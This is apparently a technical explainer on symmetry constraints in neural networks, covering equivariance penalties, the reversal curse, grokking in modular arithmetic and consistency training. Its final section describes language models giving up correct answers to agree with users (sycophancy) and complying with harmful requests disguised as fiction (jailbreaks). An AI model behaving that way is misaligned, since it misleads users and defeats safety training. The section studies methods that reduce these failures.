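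The method starts with the same strength for every symmetry and compares the sizes of their penalties early in training. Where the data contradict a symmetry, its penalty stays large because fitting the data keeps the weights away from symmetric values, so the method lowers the strength for that symmetry. In one experiment, the data had exact symmetry around the z-axis but only approximate symmetry around x and y. The method kept the strength for z at 100 and lowered the other two to 2.91 and 3.07.

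The task in that experiment was to predict the moment of inertia of five particles, a 3-by-3 matrix that describes how hard they are to rotate about different axes. Kim and colleagues perturbed the correct outputs in several ways and compared networks with similar numbers of parameters:

| Symmetry of the data | Ordinary network | Hard-wired for all rotations and reflections | Separate penalties |
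|---|---|---|---|
| Exact for all rotations and reflections | 4.25 | 1.13 | 0.27 |
| Exact around the x-axis only | 2.84 | 62.36 | 0.25 |
| Only approximate | 6.81 | 10.65 | 0.34 |

The numbers are mean squared errors. Hard-wiring too much symmetry raised the error to 22 times that of the ordinary network when only the x-axis symmetry was exact. In the first row, the network with the soft penalty had only a quarter of the hard-wired network's error, even though the symmetry was exact. The bias-variance calculation doesn't explain this result. The hard-wired network may have been harder to train or less expressive at that size.

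In another synthetic task, rotation symmetry was exact but scaling symmetry was not. A network with only rotation symmetry built in had an average error of 0.039, compared with 0.044 using the penalties, although its results varied more.

Kim and colleagues also predicted the paths of vehicles from 16,814 training trajectories recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. They tried three ways of rescaling the coordinates. Scaling each coordinate by a different factor distorts rotated paths, so this ordinary preprocessing step weakens a symmetry in the original data. The penalised network outperformed the alternatives overall, including networks with hard-wired symmetries.

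### Letting training set the strength

More recent methods adjust the amount of symmetry continuously during training. *Learning (Approximately) Equivariant Networks via Constrained Optimization* (Manolache, Chamon and Niepert, 2025) builds each layer from an equivariant part plus γ times an unconstrained part. Training starts with γ = 1 and has to reach γ = 0. A multiplier works like an adjustable penalty strength and grows as long as γ stays positive.

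If the data have the symmetry, γ tends to zero. Otherwise, γ may oscillate, or the multiplier may settle at a nonzero value. Manolache and colleagues treat either outcome as evidence that the data break the symmetry, and a second version of their method then allows some asymmetry to remain.

Noise can produce the same signal even when the true rule is symmetric. In the shared account with a correct record of 3 and a mistaken one of 2.7, the best-fit weights differ by 0.3, and holding the difference at zero requires a multiplier of 0.3.

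Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, learn a separate amount of asymmetry for each layer. Their method, RECM, compares the layer's inputs and the correct outputs with transformed copies of both. The asymmetry that remains at the end has an upper bound proportional to the distance between the original distribution and its symmetrised version. They tested it on recordings of human movement, where the task was to predict how a person continues to run or walk:

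| Training method | Mean squared error, running | Mean squared error, walking |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant throughout | 33.9 | 8.1 |
| Manolache and colleagues, exact symmetry at the end | 32.6 | 7.5 |
| Manolache and colleagues, approximate symmetry at the end | 23.8 | 7.4 |
| RECM | 22.6 | 6.6 |

Allowing approximate symmetry reduced the error on running by about 30%. RECM did slightly better and did not require separate training runs to compare exact with approximate symmetry.

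However, these methods respond to asymmetry in the training data, which can exist even if the task is symmetric. RECM was tested on ModelNet40, a collection of three-dimensional objects. When the objects had random orientations, the asymmetric parts of the network shrank to zero and accuracy was 80%. When all objects were aligned, some layers remained asymmetric and accuracy was 90%, compared with 68% for the exactly equivariant network. The task did not require this asymmetry. The asymmetry remained because orientation helps to predict the category in this dataset, as Lawrence and colleagues found. If the developer added the symmetry to stop the model from relying on orientation, automatic relaxation can therefore restore that reliance.

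A soft penalty can also fail to remove all the unwanted information from a representation. *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks* (Ali, Liò and Vicary, 2025) studies networks trained with a penalty that encourages them to represent all rotated copies of an image identically. It proves that, for smooth networks whose architecture does not force invariance, training almost surely shrinks the differences between these representations without eliminating them. In an experiment on digits in four orientations, a linear classifier could still recover the orientation from the penalised representation with 60.6% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. Later layers can amplify such small differences.

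### Slow penalties and difficult optimisation

In the original two-weight model, a weak penalty moves the weights slowly along the line of solutions that fit the training point perfectly. When λ is small, the loss has a curvature of about 3.6λ in that direction. With a step size of 0.1, the remaining distance to the symmetric solution halves about every 1.9/λ steps. That is about 190 steps for λ = 0.01 and about 1,900 for λ = 0.001, whereas the error on the training point halves at every step.

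Increasing λ solves this problem only up to a point. At the same step size, training diverges once λ exceeds about 4.8, because each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Stronger penalties need smaller steps, which slow the rest of training. Earlier work on larger models had reported negligible effects from penalties weighted much less than the task loss, so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, gave their symmetry term the same weight as the task loss.

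Enforcing exact symmetry can cause optimisation problems even when the symmetry is correct. A point can be a local minimum of the loss among symmetric networks even though the loss decreases in a direction that breaks the symmetry. Training restricted to symmetric networks cannot move in that direction.

*Improving Equivariant Model Training via Constraint Relaxation* (Pertigkiozoglou, Chatzipantazis and colleagues, 2024) adds a non-equivariant term to the intermediate layers during training and gradually constrains it until the network is exactly equivariant again. The final networks generalised better in the paper's experiments. Similarly, adding RECM to an equivariant network lowered its error on a simulation of five charged particles, where rotation symmetry is exact.

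The extra terms are usually dense layers, which connect every input to every output and can need far more weights than the equivariant layers beside them. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (Michaeli, Maron and Soudry, 2026) instead adds a signal to the network's input. For a rotation-equivariant network, the signal can be a single fixed vector. The output would rotate with the object if the vector rotated too, but the vector stays fixed, so the output can depend on the object's orientation.

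During training the vector shrinks to zero, which restores exact symmetry. The symmetry violation is at most proportional to the vector's length, though the constant of proportionality can grow quickly with the number of layers. On five architectures, this method performed as well as or better than training with exact symmetry throughout, with little extra computation. Michaeli and colleagues say it remains unclear why relaxation helps.

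### Computing costs

A penalty on outputs requires the model to process transformed inputs as well as the originals. With M transformed copies of each example, a training step takes about M + 1 times as much computation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used five copies, so training took six times as much. Kim and colleagues' penalty acts on the weights, so it needs no additional inputs, but the developer has to calculate which weights have each symmetry in every layer.

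Penalties add no computation when the finished model makes predictions, whereas an equivariant architecture can require more computation for every prediction. *Relaxed Equivariance via Multitask Learning* (2024) trains an ordinary network with a weighted symmetry loss and reports predictions up to 10 times faster, and training up to 2.5 times faster, than with equivariant networks. A developer who expects to make many predictions may therefore save computation overall with a penalty, even if it slows each training step.

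Approximately equivariant architectures can be large, too. Ali and colleagues instead penalise violations of a fixed transformation rule in an internal layer. Their penalty adds no trainable weights, and only its strength needs tuning. The methods they compared it with often needed 5 to 20 times as many weights.

Development time also counts. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes that training recipes for equivariant networks are less standardised, and that the main bottleneck in large industrial projects is often the time people spend on development and debugging.

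### Whether built-in symmetry still helps at large scale

With enough data and computation, a model might learn a symmetry without help. AlphaFold 3, a 2024 model that predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, uses a non-equivariant architecture with augmentation. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this approach generally works better as models grow.

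Their task was to predict the motion of colliding rigid objects, which has exact rotation, translation and reflection symmetry if the direction of gravity rotates with the scene. They compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one, using training budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The equivariant model had about half the error of the ordinary one at every budget.

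With a budget of C operations, the fitted error was 1.03/C^0.268 for the ordinary model and 0.14/C^0.236 for the equivariant one. If extrapolated, these curves cross near 10²⁷ operations, beyond which the ordinary model would be better. But the confidence intervals for the two exponents overlap, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the gap shrinks. Brehmer and colleagues decline to extrapolate beyond the range they tested.

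The equivariant model's advantage was much larger with little data, but augmentation could remove that extra advantage. After thousands of passes through a small dataset, the ordinary model with augmentation was as data-efficient as the equivariant model. When each example appeared only once, augmentation made no difference.

Counting operations may make the equivariant model look more efficient than it is in practice. The count includes the roughly ten times as many operations it used per weight, but not its software's poorer use of the hardware, so two models with the same nominal budget could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten. With ten times the computation, the best size for an ordinary model was about twice as large, while the best size for an equivariant model was nearly five times as large. A training recipe tuned for one architecture can therefore put the other at a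 disadvantage.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a stronger effect when they trained models on 34 million examples to predict the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The advantage of the equivariant models grew with scale. Ten times more computation reduced the error by about 28% for an unconstrained network and by about 60% for eSEN, the best equivariant one. The equivariant models also kept their advantage when the comparison was based on training time.

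Symmetry may not explain the whole difference, because the architectures differed in other ways. For example, eSEN improved faster with scale when it used more detailed geometric features, although both versions were equivariant. The unconstrained network was also fairly basic, because ordinary transformers had been unstable on this task.

The same study is less favourable to soft methods. Adding a symmetry loss to the unconstrained network did not change how quickly the error fell with computation. Since the loss made training take six times as much computation, the fitted curve implies an error about 29% higher at equal computation. This loss compared predictions on rotated molecules with rotated labels, so it was a form of augmentation, and each molecule appeared only once during training. When the network was trained on 1% of the data for 100 passes, augmentation prevented the overfitting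 that otherwise stopped progress. The study tested only one symmetry loss, and other penalties may behave differently.

Other work on atoms and molecules suggests the opposite. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) cites recent benchmarks in which unconstrained models matched or outperformed equivariant ones, and their imperfect symmetry caused negligible errors. It notes that unconstrained models may need longer training to learn what equivariant models have built in. The tutorial on rotational equivariance also mentions recent suggestions that exact symmetry may keep models from scaling optimally as data increase.

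Even the saving in data is hard to measure precisely. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) uses an artificial task where the size of the symmetry group can vary. In theory, doubling the group should halve the data needed, which is a value of 1 on the paper's scale. The estimate was 1.28, but the interval that allows for variation between group sizes as well as between runs went from −0.63 to 1.72, so the results are consistent with no saving. The harm from a wrong symmetry was clearer, since a model with the wrong group did worse than one without any symmetry, even though the wrong group's orbits were the same size as the right group's.

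The two-weight calculation helps to separate approximate from exact symmetries in this debate. Enforcing an approximate symmetry exactly eventually does harm as data accumulate. If the symmetry is exact, as in these physical tasks, enforcing it remains correct with more data, so any disadvantage must come from optimisation, limited expressiveness or the computation required.

All these comparisons also measure average accuracy, usually on data like the training set, whereas a developer correcting an unwanted bias needs the model to behave well on cases the training set lacks. If every training image is upright, a thousand times more upright images still do not determine the model's behaviour on rotated ones. Scale can replace a symmetry in correcting such a bias only if the additional data include the missing cases.

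### Setting the strength on held-out data

Kim and colleagues define the best strengths as those that give the lowest error on held-out validation data. This is sensible if the validation data resemble the inputs the model will receive in use. But if they come from the same source as the training data, tuning on them may favour the unwanted solution. For example, augmentation lowered accuracy on upright ModelNet40 objects, so a developer who tuned on those alone would choose no augmentation.

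The validation set therefore needs transformed inputs, and at least some of their labels should come from new measurements or human judgement. If we swapped the payments in the currency example and copied the old balance as the label, the best predictions on this set would be symmetric however different the currencies were, so the test would always favour the strongest penalty.

A practical procedure is:

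1. Set aside ordinary examples and independently labelled transformed examples. Decide how much each group should count, based on how often such inputs will occur in use and how serious errors on them would be.
2. Train one model with λ = 0, one with exact symmetry if a suitable architecture exists, and several with values of λ between 0.01 and 100 times the strength at which the penalty and the task loss have gradients of similar size. Give the λ = 0 model the same batches and the same training time.
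3. Continue each run until the symmetry violation on held-out inputs has levelled off, even if the training loss stopped falling long before. If a strong penalty makes training unstable, reduce the step size before rejecting that λ.
4. Repeat the best few settings with different random starting weights, and choose the λ with the lowest weighted error. If several are equally good within the variation between runs, prefer the strongest one if the symmetry follows from the definition of the task, and the weakest if it is only a guess.
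5. Measure the chosen model once on examples that played no part in the choice, and tune λ again if the amount of data changes substantially.

The search can be coarse. In the two-weight example with d = 0.2, every λ above about 2.7 gives an error within 10% of the best, and with d = 3 every λ below 0.07 does. This range is narrowest when asymmetry and noise are about equal, but it still runs from 0.26 to 0.96, so trying values a factor of three apart is enough. With several symmetries, the number of runs in a full search grows quickly, and testing five strengths for each of three symmetries takes 125 runs. The automatic rule of Kim and colleagues can give a starting point, but it also relies on the training data, so the developer still has to test the resulting strengths on transformed examples.

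## Two worked cases: reversed facts and arithmetic

Two recent papers use symmetry to change how small transformers learn. In the first, extra training data, with no symmetry penalty, lead the model to a solution that ordinary training does not reach. In the second, a penalty on symmetry violations mostly leads to the same solution as training without it, but much sooner.

### Facts that work in only one direction

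A language model trained on "Alice's husband is Bob" often cannot answer who Bob's wife is. Researchers call this the reversal curse. The training loss does not measure this failure, because the second question never occurs in training.

The symmetry here swaps the two people and replaces "husband" with "wife". It acts on a question and its answer together, whereas in the shared account a developer could swap the inputs without knowing the output.

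The exchange is valid only if the second relation is the inverse of the first. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping A and B alone can produce a statement that the original fact does not support. For example, "Bob is a teacher" does not imply that a teacher in some other sentence is Bob, so a model that reversed such statements would be making a new error.

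*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the reversal curse partly to the training objective, while *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) attributes it to asymmetric weights, since the weights that make "Bob" likely after "Alice" differ from those that make "Alice" likely after "Bob".

### Why training stores only one direction

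*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives the reversal curse from the implicit bias of a one-layer transformer. The model's input is a name and a relation, such as "Alice, husband", and its output is a score for every possible answer. The scores depend on a matrix W with a row for each answer and a column for each input name. The entry in row "Bob" and column "Alice" measures how strongly "Alice" in the input supports the answer "Bob".

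The transformer stores W as a product of two matrices. Writing a single weight as a product gives rise to an L1 penalty, and the matrix counterpart of that penalty is the nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks space along certain perpendicular directions.

As with the maximum-margin classifier, only the direction of the weights can converge. Ma and colleagues use an earlier theorem to relate this direction to the problem of finding the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that give each correct answer a lead of at least 1 over every other answer. The theorem requires very small steps and a loss that at some point falls below 1. It guarantees only a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, which may not be the minimum itself.

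Their own two theorems describe the minimum, under these assumptions:

- The attention is fixed, so that the name and the relation always have equal weight.
- Each name has its own embedding (the vector that represents it), perpendicular to all the others, and the two factors of W are large enough to represent any W.
- The embedding of "wife" is the negative of the embedding of "husband".
- The minimisation problem has a single solution.

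The third assumption matters most, because "wife" never occurs in this model's training data. Ma and colleagues justify the assumption by the old observation that relations between words often correspond to fixed directions, as in "king − man + woman ≈ queen".

The first theorem covers a model trained on only the "husband" facts for two or more couples. When the model receives "Bob, wife", it gives the correct answer exactly the same score as every other wife's name, because nothing in the matrix links Bob to Alice in particular.

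### Adding statements of the form "A is A"

The remedy is to add an identity statement for every person, such as "the name of Alice is Alice". These statements contain no information about who is married to whom. Ma and colleagues call them an identity bridge, a term from earlier work on two-step reasoning. In the theory, the identity relation has a zero embedding, because "husband" followed by "wife" leads back to the same person and the two embeddings add up to zero.

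The second theorem says that with these statements the correct wife scores strictly higher than every other name, including Bob's. The proof involves a 2-by-2 matrix, and a simplified version of it shows why the preference changes. Each entry is the extra score that the matching name gets over other names of the same group:

| | Question names Alice | Question names Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is Alice | identity statement about Alice | x, the reverse fact |
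| Answer is Bob | "Alice's husband is Bob" | identity statement about Bob |

The simplification is that every entry the training data require equals 1, although the theorems allow larger values. With the "husband" facts alone, the rows are (0, x) and (1, 0). With the identity statements, they are (1, x) and (1, 1).

For a 2-by-2 matrix, the square of the nuclear norm equals the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. In the first case this is 1 + x² + 2|x|, so the nuclear norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest at x = 0. In the second case it is

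3 + x² + 2|1 − x|,

which equals 4 + (1 − x)² for x up to 1 and (1 + x)² beyond that. The nuclear norm is therefore smallest at x = 1:

| x | Nuclear norm, "husband" facts only | Nuclear norm with identity statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At x = 1 the two rows are the same, so one singular value is zero. Storing the reverse fact makes the matrix simpler once the other three entries are in place.

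This recipe restores the symmetry by changing which of the perfect fits has the smallest nuclear norm. The matrices with x = 0 and x = 1 fit the identity statements equally well, but with the extra data the symmetric one has the smallest norm, so the existing implicit bias selects it. No term in the loss penalises a difference between the forward and reverse answers.

The 2-by-2 matrix explains why the model scores Alice above other wives, but we need the assumption about "wife" to explain why it scores her above Bob. Let h be the amount by which the word "husband" raises the scores of all husbands relative to all wives. For the identity statement about Alice, where the relation contributes nothing, "Alice" must score at least 1 higher than "Bob". For the "husband" question, "Bob" must score at least 1 higher than "Alice", so h must be at least 2.

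When the model is asked who Bob's wife is, the name "Bob" alone puts the answer "Bob" ahead of "Alice" because of the identity statement about Bob. The lead is 1 if it is no larger than the data require. The "wife" embedding is the negative of the "husband" embedding, so it moves the scores by h towards the wives, and "Alice" wins by at least 1. If the "wife" embedding contributed nothing, the model would answer that Bob's wife is Bob.

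### Results on a language model

Ma and colleagues first trained the one-layer transformer on ten couples. When trained with the identity statements, it answered all the reverse questions correctly. Without them, it performed about as well as it had before training. In both cases, the trained weights matched the predicted matrix.

They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion weights, on 100 couples made by pairing real names at random. The training data contained three kinds of statement for each couple, written as questions and answers:

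1. The name of Alice's husband is Bob (repeated six times).
2. The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
3. The name of Bob is Bob.

The model then answered nearly 50% of the questions about the husbands' wives correctly, compared with around zero after training on the forward facts alone. A second task with parents and children gave similar results. The training loss fell to zero with both datasets.

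The second statement is a rewritten "the name of Alice is Alice". With the plain form, the model never learned to reverse the facts. It answered about 60% of the test questions with the husband's own name, as the one-layer model would if "wife" contributed nothing. Even with the rewritten form, it first learned to copy the name after "wife of", and this tendency later competed with the correct answer.

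Ma and colleagues explain the difference by treating "Alice's husband" as a person with two attributes in the training data, a name and a wife. Bob has the same name, so the model can infer that Alice is his wife too. Similarly, a model that learns that one resident of Japan speaks Japanese may infer that another does. Ma and colleagues prove that the two forms lead to the same minimisation problem in the one-layer model, so the theory does not predict that only one works in practice.

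Accuracy also fell as the names took up more tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. It was close to 100% when the names were one-token numbers, about 50% for two-token names such as Sophia, and about 10% for three-token names such as Catalina. The theory represents every name by one token, so it does not cover this difference.

Success also depended on weight decay, as the theory suggests, because decay on two factors favours a small nuclear norm. Accuracy was 12% with a decay of 0.15, peaked at 55% with 0.30 and fell to 33% with 0.45. The main results come from a search over learning rates and decay strengths, so an untuned run would probably do worse.

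The training data never contain the test questions, but the rewritten statements contain the reverse relation. For example, "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "the name of Alice's husband is Bob" together imply that Bob's wife is Alice. The developer therefore has to know which relation reverses which, as they would if they added reversed copies of the facts.

### Whether a reverse relation is a negative

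Evidence from models trained from scratch only partly supports the assumption that "wife" is the negative of "husband". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained transformers with about 206 million weights on 1,000 invented families. The training data included every relation for half of the families but left out who was whose father or mother for the other half. The models could infer these missing relations from the remaining ones.

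All 27 models fitted the training data perfectly. Those with weight decay below 1 consistently failed on the missing facts. With stronger decay, some runs answered almost all of them and others still failed, even when only the random seed differed.

Kim and colleagues then tested how a successful model represented relations internally. If a relation is a fixed vector that leads from one person to the other, its inverse is the negative of that vector, as in the theory. They found such vectors only for husband and wife. But all eight relations fitted a different form, in which a relation is a matrix M that combines the vectors s and o for two people into a score sᵀMo. Transposing M swaps the two people's roles, and the transposed matrix for "husband" identified wives.

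These models had seen both directions of each relation in half of the families, so they could learn the symmetry from data. In the one-layer model, the symmetry comes from the assumption about the embeddings. Ma and colleagues' recipe also worked about half the time for parents and children, even though Kim and colleagues found no such vectors for that relation. The negative embedding may therefore be sufficient but not necessary.

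### Delayed generalisation in arithmetic

In the second case, a model first memorises the training answers and only later learns the rule. The task is modular addition, in which the model adds two whole numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number p, much as hours on a clock start again after twelve. With p = 113 there are 12,769 possible questions, and a typical experiment trains on 30% of them. A small transformer soon answers all the training questions correctly but does badly on the unseen questions. Much later, its accuracy on the unseen questions rises abruptly to 100%.

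*Grokking* (2022) reported and named this delay. The paper also observed that operations where the order of the inputs does not matter tend to need less training data than similar ones where it does. It suggested that this may depend partly on the architecture, since a transformer can easily learn to ignore input order.

Hwang and Park (2026), in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, argue that the model generalises when it learns the symmetries of the task. They studied three kinds of task:

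| Task | What the model predicts | Relation between correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | The result of an operation on two numbers | x + y = y + x, and (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) |
| Graph distances | The number of steps on the shortest path between two points of a network | If b is on a shortest path from a to c, the distances from a to b and from b to c add up to the distance from a to c |
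| Comparisons | Which of two people is older, taller or heavier | If a < b and b < c, then a < c |

Only the first relation, x + y = y + x, is strictly a task symmetry. The others connect the answers to several questions. For operations without these properties, such as subtraction, Hwang and Park use substitutes like x − (−y) = y − (−x).

### Measuring the violation

The model's output is a probability for each possible answer. Hwang and Park compare two sets of probabilities p and q with the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is

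½ Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ/qᵢ),

where the sum runs over all answers. It is zero only if the probabilities are identical. If there were two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for x + y but 0.5 each for y + x, the violation would be 0.44.

For graph distances, they calculate the probability of each total length from the predicted probabilities for the two parts of a path, as one would for the sum of two dice. They then compare the results with the model's direct prediction for the whole path.

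For comparisons, the measure uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by that of the other. It compares the direct prediction for a and c with the prediction obtained by adding the log-odds for a and b to those for b and c. A model can order all three pairs correctly and still have a nonzero violation. For example, the violation is about 0.07 if the log-odds are 1 for every pair.

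Across 20 training runs per task, Hwang and Park found what they call a soft threshold. Runs whose violation fell below a certain level reached perfect test accuracy and the others did not, although the boundary was not perfectly sharp.

This is weaker evidence for a cause than it may seem, because a model that answers every question correctly and confidently must have a low violation, since correct answers satisfy the relations. A threshold would therefore appear even if something else caused both the accuracy and the symmetry. Better evidence would be a model that clearly learned the symmetry before it generalised. Tan and Huang (2023), in *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint*, looked for this in modular addition and found that a model trained in the ordinary way hardly learned x + y = y + x, even on the training pairs, until it generalised.

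### A penalty that shortens the delay

An intervention is a better test. Tan and Huang added 100 times the squared difference between the model's raw outputs for x + y and y + x to the loss, and the model generalised sooner. Hwang and Park extended this to their other relations, adding their violation measure to the loss with a weight of 1. Their penalties consistently reduced the number of training steps needed to reach perfect test accuracy. Penalties that favour simple internal representations, including one on the nuclear norm, also helped, but less.

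The largest speed-up, a factor of up to about a hundred, was in a two-layer fully connected network rather than a transformer. This network was trained on 80% of the modular additions without weight decay, and it also reached perfect accuracy without the penalty. Similarly, Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found that two-layer networks learn such tasks with plain gradient descent and no regularisation.

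In these arithmetic experiments, the model learns the rule with or without the penalty, which affects only when this happens. Memorisation is a temporary stage here, whereas the one-layer transformer trained on "husband" facts has no tendency to learn the reverse facts later.

### Whether symmetry causes the generalisation

Hwang and Park take the speed-up as evidence that learning the symmetry drives generalisation. But the penalty also gives the model information about the answers. If a random 30% of the additions are in the training set, applying x + y = y + x extends their labels to about 51% of all pairs, since a pair lacks a label only if both orders are missing from the set.

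The other law goes much further. Suppose the training set does not contain 20 + 30 but does contain 15 + 5 = 20, 5 + 30 = 35 and 15 + 35 = 50. Then

20 + 30 = (15 + 5) + 30 = 15 + (5 + 30) = 15 + 35 = 50.

There are 113 ways to split the first number like this. With 51% of the pairs known, all three additions are known for about 0.51³ = 13% of the splits, or about 15 splits for a typical missing pair. The training examples and the two laws therefore determine practically the whole addition table, so a model that fits the examples and satisfies both laws everywhere has to be right, whatever made the unpenalised model generalise.

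For graphs and comparisons, the penalty encodes knowledge of the answers even more directly. Hwang and Park choose points that lie on a true shortest path and people in their true order. If the training data give distances of 2 and 3 for the two parts of a path, the penalty in effect gives the model the total of 5. A developer could not reliably choose these points without already knowing the distances.

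Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, separates the content of the information from the effect of having an extra loss. A one-layer transformer learned addition with p = 97, while an additional loss pulled together its internal representations of certain training pairs. Howe varied only which pairs belonged together:

| Pairs that the loss groups together | Runs that generalised within 50,000 epochs | Median time relative to the same run without the loss |
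|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 10 of 10 | 1 |
| Same sum | 22 of 30 | 0.80 to 1.22, depending on strength |
| Same difference | 14 of 15 | 1.25 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 | at least 2.2 |

Adding a number to one input and subtracting it from the other leaves the sum unchanged, so pairs with the same sum are the orbits of this task symmetry. Grouping pairs by difference imposes the wrong symmetry, because adding the same number to both inputs generally changes their sum. Yet almost all runs that grouped pairs by difference generalised. Howe's explanation is that sums and differences require the same periodic features of the individual numbers, while random groups can only be memorised.

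The correct symmetry gave the fastest single run, which took 2,000 epochs instead of 5,500, but it also prevented some runs from generalising in time. Howe attributes these failures to much larger weights, a side effect of the loss. When the weights were kept the same size as in the matching ordinary run at every step, all ten runs at the highest strength generalised, with a median speed-up of 6.6. Keeping the weights at a constant, smaller size raised the median speed-up to 8.6.

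This supports the claim that information about the symmetry can shorten the delay. But Howe did not repeat the size-controlled runs with the other groupings, so some of the speed-up may come from the extra loss itself, which also keeps the model from becoming overconfident. The evidence comes from one task and one small architecture.

Other interventions also change the delay. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) mixed a tenth of another example's internal representation into each example's own, which postponed generalisation by about 5,000 steps on average. It proposes that the model generalises when its representations concentrate in fewer directions. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) instead attributes the delay to an early phase in which the network behaves like a model with fixed features. It proves that such models need to train on a constant fraction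 of all possible pairs to generalise, because of the task's symmetry. These explanations could all be partly right, so an effect on the delay does not establish that symmetry is the main cause.

A symmetry can still decide whether the model generalises at all when data are scarce. *Acceleration of Grokking in Learning Arithmetic Operations via Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation* (2024) used augmentation with swapped pairs instead of a penalty, and measured the steps until the model generalised:

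| Task and number of training examples | Ordinary training | With swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 5,000 | 27,167 | 10,171 |
| Addition, 4,000 | 15,359 | 31,699 |
| Addition, 3,000 | did not generalise | did not generalise |
| Multiplication, 5,000 | 32,839 | 7,419 |
| Multiplication, 4,000 | did not generalise | 31,419 |
| Multiplication, 3,000 | did not generalise | did not generalise |

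The times vary widely between runs, so the slower result for addition may be due to chance. In multiplication with 4,000 examples, accuracy stopped at 60% with ordinary training, but with the swapped pairs the model learned the full rule. With 3,000 examples, the swapped pairs raised accuracy from 35% to 54%, but the model still did not generalise.

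## Training language models to ignore irrelevant cues

Language models often give up a correct answer to agree with a user who suggests a wrong one, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Safety training has a similar weakness. A model may refuse a direct harmful request but comply when the user disguises it, for example as part of a story.

Sycophancy and jailbreaks are both failures of invariance. Adding "I think it's B" to a factual question doesn't change the correct answer, and a fictional frame doesn't make a dangerous request safe. The transformation adds an irrelevant cue to a prompt, so the orbit of a question contains the clean prompt and every version with a cue. If the model already responds well to the clean prompt, that response is also right for all the other versions. Consistency training uses this symmetry to train a model on its own good responses.

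### Matching responses and matching activations

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) introduced the simplest version, known as BCT:

1. Give the model a clean prompt and save its response.
2. Add a cue to the prompt.
3. Train the model to give the saved response to the prompt with the cue.

If y is the saved response and x′ is the prompt with the cue, the loss is −log p(y | x′), the usual loss for fine-tuning a language model. BCT is therefore a form of data augmentation in which the labels are the model's own earlier responses.

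*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compared BCT with a new method that uses the model's activations. These are the internal vectors of numbers that a transformer computes for each token and updates layer by layer.

An initial experiment tested the idea without any training. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, answered multiple-choice questions containing a cue, while its activations on each prompt were replaced with those from the same prompt without the cue. The model avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, compared with 49% without this replacement. Replacing the activations in only one middle layer gave 65%.

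Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to produce the clean activations by itself. Its loss is the average of

‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²,

where x is the clean prompt, h gives the activations of the model in training, and h₀ gives those of the original model. The average covers all layers, but only the tokens in the longest ending that the two prompts share. If the cue comes before the question, the shared ending is the whole question with its answer options. Irpan and colleagues tried matching all tokens, but training was less stable.

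The clean activations stay fixed, because otherwise training could lower the loss by altering the good behaviour the model is supposed to copy.

ACT raised the rate at which Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy to 64%, less than half the improvement from replacing the activations directly. The direct replacement was exact and covered the whole prompt, whereas ACT matches the activations only approximately and only on the shared ending.

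### Results on sycophancy

Irpan and colleagues trained four open Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from Google, on questions where the user prefers a wrong answer. They then tested the models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. They measured sycophancy on questions with wrong suggestions added and general accuracy on the unmodified questions.

They also tried two alternatives. One was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to make the response to the clean prompt more likely relative to the response to the prompt with the cue. The other was ordinary fine-tuning on responses from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model.

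| Training | Gemma 3 27B, sycophancy avoided | Gemma 3 27B, MMLU | Gemini 2.5 Flash, sycophancy avoided | Gemini 2.5 Flash, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 81.4% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Older responses | 73.0% | 79.7% | 81.4% | 66.4% |
| DPO | 72.5% | 82.9% | 73.0% | 89.6% |
| ACT | 80.1% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 87.8% |
| BCT | 79.5% | 82.3% | 89.2% | 89.1% |

On Gemma 3 27B, both consistency methods, BCT and ACT, improved resistance to the cue by about twelve percentage points without lowering general accuracy. The gains on Gemini were much smaller. BCT reduced the failure rate from 14.0% to 10.8% but lowered general accuracy by about one point. ACT's gain of 0.7 points is within the margin of error, and it lowered general accuracy by 2.5 points.

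DPO was the best method on Gemma 2 2B, where it raised avoidance from 48.9% to 72.0%, but it made Gemini more sycophantic.

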